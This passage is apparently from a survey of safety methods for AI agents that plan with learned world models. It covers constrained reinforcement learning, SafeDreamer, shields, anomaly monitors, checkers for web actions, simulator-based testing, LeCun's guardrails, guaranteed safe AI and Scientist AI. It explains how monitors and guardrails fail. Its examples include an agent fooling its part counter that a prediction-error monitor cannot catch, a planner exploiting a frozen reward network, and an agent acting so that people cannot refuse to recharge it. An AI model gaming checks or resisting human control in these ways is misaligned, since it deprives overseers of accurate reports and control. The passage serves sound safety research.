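while keeping E[c(0) + γ × c(1) + γ² × c(2) + …] ≤ b

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, γ is the discount factor and b is the limit. Most methods solve this with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

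return − λ × (cost − b)

The agent tries to maximise this quantity. Meanwhile, the training program raises the multiplier λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is under the limit, but never below zero.

Suppose the workshop machine can cut fast, for a return of 100 per shift and an expected cost of 3, or slowly, for a return of 80 and an expected cost of 1. The limit on average cost is 2. When λ is 5, fast cutting scores 95 and slow cutting 85, so the agent cuts fast and exceeds the limit, which raises λ. When λ is 15, the scores are 85 and 95, so the agent cuts slowly. The scores are equal when λ is 10. The best policy within the limit cuts fast on half of the shifts, for an average cost of 2 and an average return of 90. Nobody has to decide in advance how many parts an injury is worth, but the agent earns the highest return by letting its average cost rise all the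 way to the limit.

A limit on average cost can also allow rare disasters. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, the agent may cause an average of one disaster per hundred episodes. At that rate, 1,000 episodes would include about ten disasters, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. A policy that scratches the paint in every episode, at a cost of 0.01 each time, has the same average. Designers can treat the two policies differently by limiting the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, which is 1 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. But an estimate of that average from 1,000 episodes is rough because it uses only ten of them.

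Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.997, a collision 1,000 steps ahead counts as only 0.05 of a collision.

A limit of zero is hard to learn because safe behaviour removes the examples of harm that the agent learns from. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations.

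### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added costs to the third version of Dreamer. The world model learns to predict the cost of each step, and a second critic learns to estimate the costs that lie beyond the rollout. One variant plans at every step:

1. Encode the latest observation as the world model's internal state.
2. Propose 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long.
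3. Predict the rewards and costs of each sequence, and scale its cost up to the length of a whole episode.
4. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, discard the others and rank the rest by predicted return. If too few do, rank all of them by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. Centre the next proposals on the best sequences. Do this for six rounds.
6. Carry out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final round, then observe and start again.

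The scaling makes the limit strict for the near future. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one predicted collision within the 15 steps counts as about 67 collisions, far above the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues used. They did not set the limit to zero because the learned networks predict a small cost even in a completely safe situation, so the planner would have rejected every plan. Under step 4, an agent that finds no safe plan still acts, taking the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so the limit guides the planner but does not guarantee safety.

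A second variant subtracts λ times the long-run cost when it ranks the safe plans. A third uses the Lagrangian to train a policy on rollouts simulated by the learned model. It does not plan during use, so it suits machines that have to react quickly.

On five simulated navigation tasks with camera input, the third variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, at 94.3 per cent lower cost. Huang and colleagues had lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from its usual 25 to 2 for this comparison, so part of the gap may reflect a setting that LAMBDA's designers never tuned it for. The third variant also did well in three further simulators:

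| Task | SafeDreamer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Car racing, where skidding counts as cost | Reward 763, cost 0.04 | DreamerV3: reward 775, cost 580 |
| FormulaOne, a track with barriers | Reward 25.3, cost 0.43 | DreamerV3: reward 32.2, cost 56.4 |
| MetaDrive, where collisions and leaving the road count as cost | Arrived in 100% of tests, cost 2.2 | PPO with penalties in its reward: arrived in 72%, cost 14.1 |

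Making the agent safe barely reduced its reward in the racing game but cut it by about a fifth in FormulaOne. In MetaDrive, the agent learned to wait for dense traffic to clear, but Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road. It arrived in all ten tests, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Its safety cost was 2.2 per episode, well above zero.

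In the experiments, the agent's costs depended heavily on how well the world model reconstructed the scene and how large its internal state was. This fits the earlier point that a planner cannot avoid a hazard its model leaves out. But an accurate model was not enough. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator but had no critic to estimate later costs, and it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it looked only 15 steps ahead.

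### Limits that move with the agent

A fixed limit has to be loose enough for the agent to explore and tight enough to make the finished policy safe. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) replace the fixed limit with a comparison to a cautious policy. Their agent, SPOWL, has a cautious policy trained with a Lagrangian and a planner based on TD-MPC2. The planner first runs the cautious policy in the world model and averages its predicted return and cost. It then accepts only plans whose predicted return is at least as high and whose predicted cost is no higher.

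Suppose the policy's rollouts average a return of 50 and a cost of 0.4. A plan with a return of 60 and a cost of 0.3 passes, while one with a return of 70 and a cost of 0.5 fails because its cost is higher than the policy's. Before acting, SPOWL compares the two candidate actions again using its value functions, and takes the planned action only if it is at least as good as the policy's on both reward and cost. Latyshev and colleagues report nearly zero violations across a range of simulated control tasks, and better results than with fixed limits. However, if the policy is unsafe in some situation, an equally unsafe plan passes. The estimates for the policy and the plan also come from the same learned model, so errors in the model can affect both.

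For driving, Hu and colleagues train a world model that predicts how other drivers will respond to the agent and to one another. During use, the agent changes its decision or plans again if the predicted risk of an action is above a threshold. They report fewer collisions than both competing methods and human drivers in their traffic scenarios. Their measure of risk is

β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

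with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. With β at 0.5, an unfamiliar but probably harmless manoeuvre with a cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.8 has a risk of 0.45. A familiar manoeuvre that will probably end in a crash, with a cost of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, has a risk of 0.35. A threshold of 0.4 would then block the wrong one. The choice of β therefore matters a great deal, especially since uncertainty turned out to be a poor sign of danger in Zhaohui Wang's navigation experiments.

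### Shields

A shield, which is separate from the agent, checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) sets out the approach. An engineer writes down the forbidden states and a simplified model listing every possible result of each action, however unlikely. A program then works backwards from the forbidden states to find every situation in which it would already be too late to avoid them.

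Suppose a tank holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for three seconds once opened, so each opening can add 6 litres. The shield must therefore block the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 94 litres. A shield that checked only one second ahead would allow it to open at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow within two seconds. If the level sensor can be wrong by 3 litres, the threshold has to drop to 91 litres.

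This rule holds in every episode, whatever the agent has learned, whereas a cost limit holds only on average. But the rule holds only while the simplified model is right. If someone fits a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow from 94 litres even though the shield works as designed. The shield also causes false alarms, because it blocks the valve at 95 litres even on the many days when the water flows too slowly to cause an overflow.

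Writing such a model is practical for a tank but not for a kitchen, so researchers have tried simulating the agent's next steps instead. Mirco Giacobbe and colleagues, in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), wrote 43 safety properties for 30 Atari games and found that the best available agents reliably satisfied very few of them. A shield that tried out the agent's next steps in the game's own emulator made all the agents safer. Physical environments don't come with emulators, so Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli used a learned world model in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their shield simulates the policy in the world model and switches to a backup policy if too many of the simulated runs end in a violation. It did better than other safety methods on a set of Atari games, but using a learned model removes the guarantee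 of safety, because the shield allows a dangerous action if the model leaves out the hazard.

A shield can also have its own sensor. In the workshop, a light barrier that stops the tool whenever something enters the guarded area would protect the worker's hand even if the agent's world model did not represent hands. It would also stop the tool for a sleeve or a scrap of packaging, and it would not detect dangers elsewhere in the room.

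### When prediction and observation diverge

A world model can also show when an agent is in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, keep a Dreamer agent's world model running after training. The model predicts the next 16 observations, and after those steps a program averages the differences between the predicted and actual observations. A large average can trigger an emergency stop. The method doesn't need a list of hazards. It assumes that the policy and the world model learned from the same experience, so the policy is probably also unprepared for situations the model predicts badly.

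When Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by half in simulation, a walking figure fell to its knees and the error rose. The error also rose when they used a broomstick to hit a real 600-gram quadcopter in flight, and it returned to normal once the quadcopter regained its balance.

Another of their tests shows how hard it is to choose the threshold. A simulated arm fetched a ball and held it in place, with an error of about 0.4 while holding. The researchers then altered the elbow joint so that it turned further for the same command, and the error rose to about 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the healthy arm was picking up the ball, so any single threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the healthy arm. Separate thresholds for fetching and holding might solve this. The error in the predicted reward also rose sharply after the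 fault, so a monitor could combine the two signals. A handful of demonstrations cannot establish how often such a monitor would miss a fault or stop a healthy robot.

The monitor is also slow. At 20 steps a second, 16 steps take 0.8 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 16 metres. A monitor that compared only the next step would react sooner but be more sensitive to noise.

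Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to keep an agent working when its sensors become unreliable. They measure surprise as the divergence between Dreamer's encoder and its dynamics predictor, which Dreamer is trained to reduce. When surprise is unusually high, the agent ignores the sensors that cause it and acts on the rest. In driving and navigation simulators, agents with this method coped better with glare, noise and blocked cameras than agents without it, though at least one sensor always worked in the tests with several sensors. An agent with a single sensor can fall back on the world model's own prediction.

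If a child unexpectedly runs into the road and only one camera sees the child, a rule that favours the sensors that agree with the model's prediction could discard that camera's data. Stopping does not carry this risk, so it is the safer response to a surprise wherever the machine can stop safely.

A monitor that checks for prediction errors can't detect a danger that the agent predicts correctly. When the workshop agent cuts metal into slivers to make its counter give a false count, its world model predicts what happens, so the error stays low.

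### Checking a click before it happens

Software agents need similar checks, because a single click can send money or delete a customer's records. Most of these agents are language models without a separate world model, so the results are better evidence about whether a program can foresee an action's effect than about planning with learned dynamics.

In *WebGuard* (2025), Boyuan Zheng and colleagues tested how well language models predict the outcomes of actions on websites, using 4,939 actions from 193 sites that people had labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models predicted the outcome correctly less than 60 per cent of the time and recognised less than 60 per cent of the high-risk actions. After further training on such labels, a small model recognised 76 per cent of high-risk actions, up from 20 per cent, but still missed about a quarter.

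Harmful actions are rare, so false alarms outnumber real ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A checker that catches 76 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will catch about 8, miss about 2 and raise about 500 false alarms. A person who has to approve each flagged action will see more than 60 harmless ones for every harmful one, and will probably start approving them without looking.

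Some actions cause harm only later, such as deleting old logs that someone will need for an audit. *SafePred* (2026) therefore has a language model predict an action's longer-term consequences as well as the next screen, and passes the predicted risks back to the agent so that it can choose a different action. As with WebDreamer, the prediction can use only what the page shows.

### Testing a policy in a learned simulator

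The checks described so far work while the agent is running. Developers can also test a finished policy beforehand by running it inside a world model and counting its successes. This could reduce the number of physical robot tests, which are slow and sometimes dangerous.

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), Julian Quevedo and colleagues trained a video model to predict what a robot's camera would show after each action. They ran robot policies inside it and had a vision-language model judge whether each attempt succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated how well actions like those in its training data would work and overestimated unfamiliar ones. This bias is worse for safety than the reverse would be, because unfamiliar actions are the ones a developer most needs to test.

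Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checks a simulator against reality by comparing its results for eight versions of a robot policy with more than 1,600 trials on a physical two-armed robot. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with new objects and backgrounds. The researchers also used it to look for unsafe behaviour that would have been risky to provoke on the real robot.

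A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give the wrong success rate for each one. If three policies succeed in 90, 70 and 50 per cent of real attempts and the simulator gives 60, 45 and 30, the correlation is perfect but every simulated figure is too low. Such results are enough for choosing between the policies, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe enough to release. Success rates are also a poor guide to accidents, because two policies can both succeed nine times in ten while one injures people a hundred times as often as the other.

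Researchers often validate one driving simulator against another. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wei Cao and colleagues test driving policies on real scenes and on artificial views of the same scenes from nearby positions. The scores from this method explained about 80 per cent of the variation in a full simulator's results, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier method of this type. Agreement with a simulator is weaker evidence than agreement with real driving. In February 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a simulator based on Genie 3 that can generate scenes its cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado. Developers most want to test scenes like these, but have the fewest real drives to compare with the simulation.

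A simulator can also share the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues say that the value of such a test depends on whether the tester is sufficiently independent of the system it tests, and that shared data or internal representations can make both fail together. If the agent misses 10 of 100 dangerous plans, an independent tester that also misses one danger in ten would be expected to miss one of those 10. A tester trained on the same recordings might miss all of them. In the relief valve example, both would have learned from the operators' log that opening the valve causes danger, so the test would confirm the agent's mistake. Different data, different sensors and some trials on the real system all help, but a second copy of the same network does not.

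### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun proposes building safety checks into the planner, which would search for actions that minimise a task objective, such as the distance to a goal, together with guardrail objectives. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) applies the task cost to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs to the states along the way, so a robot making a delivery should not knock someone over en route. For long plans, such as a trip from New York to Paris, each level of planning has its own guardrails. LeCun (2023) defines guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and LeCun (2024) wants systems to be controllable and safe by design instead of through fine-tuning.

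An advantage of this design is that the planner would evaluate the guardrails every time it acts, whereas a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail to refuse an unusual one. LeCun also tells researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

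A guardrail that forbids a plan is stronger than one that only penalizes it. Suppose a robot's planner applies a penalty of 100 points for hitting a person and 2 points for taking a detour. If the short route has a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone, its expected penalty is 1 point, so the planner takes it. A rule forbidding any plan with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision would make the planner take the detour, but it might leave the robot unable to move in a crowd.

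The guardrails also have to detect harm from the world model's learned features, so they have the same problem as Hibbard's proposal. The features may not represent the harm, or their meaning may change as the model learns.

LeCun's 2022 paper gives the agent a fixed module, the intrinsic cost, that plays the role of pain, hunger and other innate drives. It suggests that the module could reward the agent for being near people, receiving their praise and perceiving their joy, but does not specify how to calculate any of this. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to write such a module so that a very capable agent would stay controllable or care about people. Some of the suggested drives could make matters worse. For example, an agent that avoids "hunger", in the form of a low battery,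 has a reason to make sure people can never refuse to recharge it.

Byrnes fills in the gap with a hypothetical design to show what could go wrong. People score video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the scores, and the designers freeze it and install it in the agent. The network might give very high scores to people kept in a drugged stupor who keep thanking the agent, or to a film with an odd visual texture that happens to trigger it. Freezing the network prevents the agent from rewriting it, but a planner that compares thousands of plans can still find inputs that the network scores wrongly, just as it finds errors in a world model.

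Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun has in mind. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might deal with Byrnes's objections. LeCun's slides from April 2026 show where the guardrails enter the calculation but still give no formula for any of them. The missing formulas matter less for a robot arm, where engineers can write limits on force and distance, than for the general agents both men are discussing. LeCun's paper also rules out external changes to the cost module, which, taken literally, would keep people from correcting a bad guardrail in a running agent.

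### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want proof that an agent will stay within its limits. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
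- a verifier, which produces a proof that the agent meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

A shield for a water tank is a small version of this. The proof covers every situation the model allows, including untested ones, and another program can check the proof. People would not have to understand or trust the agent itself.

Anyone relying on a proof that an agent is safe would have to trust the world model used in the proof. Suppose the safety specification for a plant with a relief valve allows danger in at most 1 per cent of minutes. According to a model learned from the operators' log, danger occurs in 0.6 per cent of minutes with the valve closed, so a verifier could prove that always keeping it closed meets the specification. The proof would be correct for the model, but the real plant would be in danger in 5 per cent of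 minutes if the valve were always closed.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this problem rules out the more ambitious versions of formal verification. Proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete and accurate enough model of a human body, a city or the internet, or the measurements needed to run one. Specifying what to prove is just as hard, since "harm to people" has no mathematical definition.

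Supporters reply that the model can allow a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one, rather than predict exactly what will happen. The tank's shield does this when it assumes the fastest possible flow. However, the verifier can approve fewer useful actions as the range widens. Supporters also accept starting with an imperfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much assurance they provide, from none to full proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed first at limited systems such as electricity grids. The approach is plausible in such fields because engineers already have good models. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer for an agent that talks to people and acts on the open internet.

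### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the agent with a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by weighting the theories by their probability, so that its answers reflect the uncertainty. The system has no reward to seize and no long-term plan for people to interrupt. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI.

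A system that only answers questions could act as a guardrail for an agent that drives a car or runs a factory. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), works out how to make that estimate cautious. The guardrail uses the prediction of a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, instead of averaging over all theories. This is much as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, except that the guardrail pursues no reward of its own. It also shares that agent's weaknesses, because the true theory has to be among those it considers and the full search is far beyond any computer.

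Removing the goals may also be harder than it sounds. Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and then taking that action. Predictions can also influence the world. If a bank's customers believe a forecast that the bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it true, so a system trained to be accurate could learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by training the system to answer as though its answers had no effect.

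Companies might also prefer agents that act on their own, because they are more useful. The guardrail version partly addresses this, since a company could keep its agent and add the check. The guardrail would still need a definition of harm, and the agent's planner would still search for plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. The 2025 paper is a research plan, not a report on a working system. Its most practical suggestion is to train the predictor separately from the agent, with no reward for approving the agent's plans.
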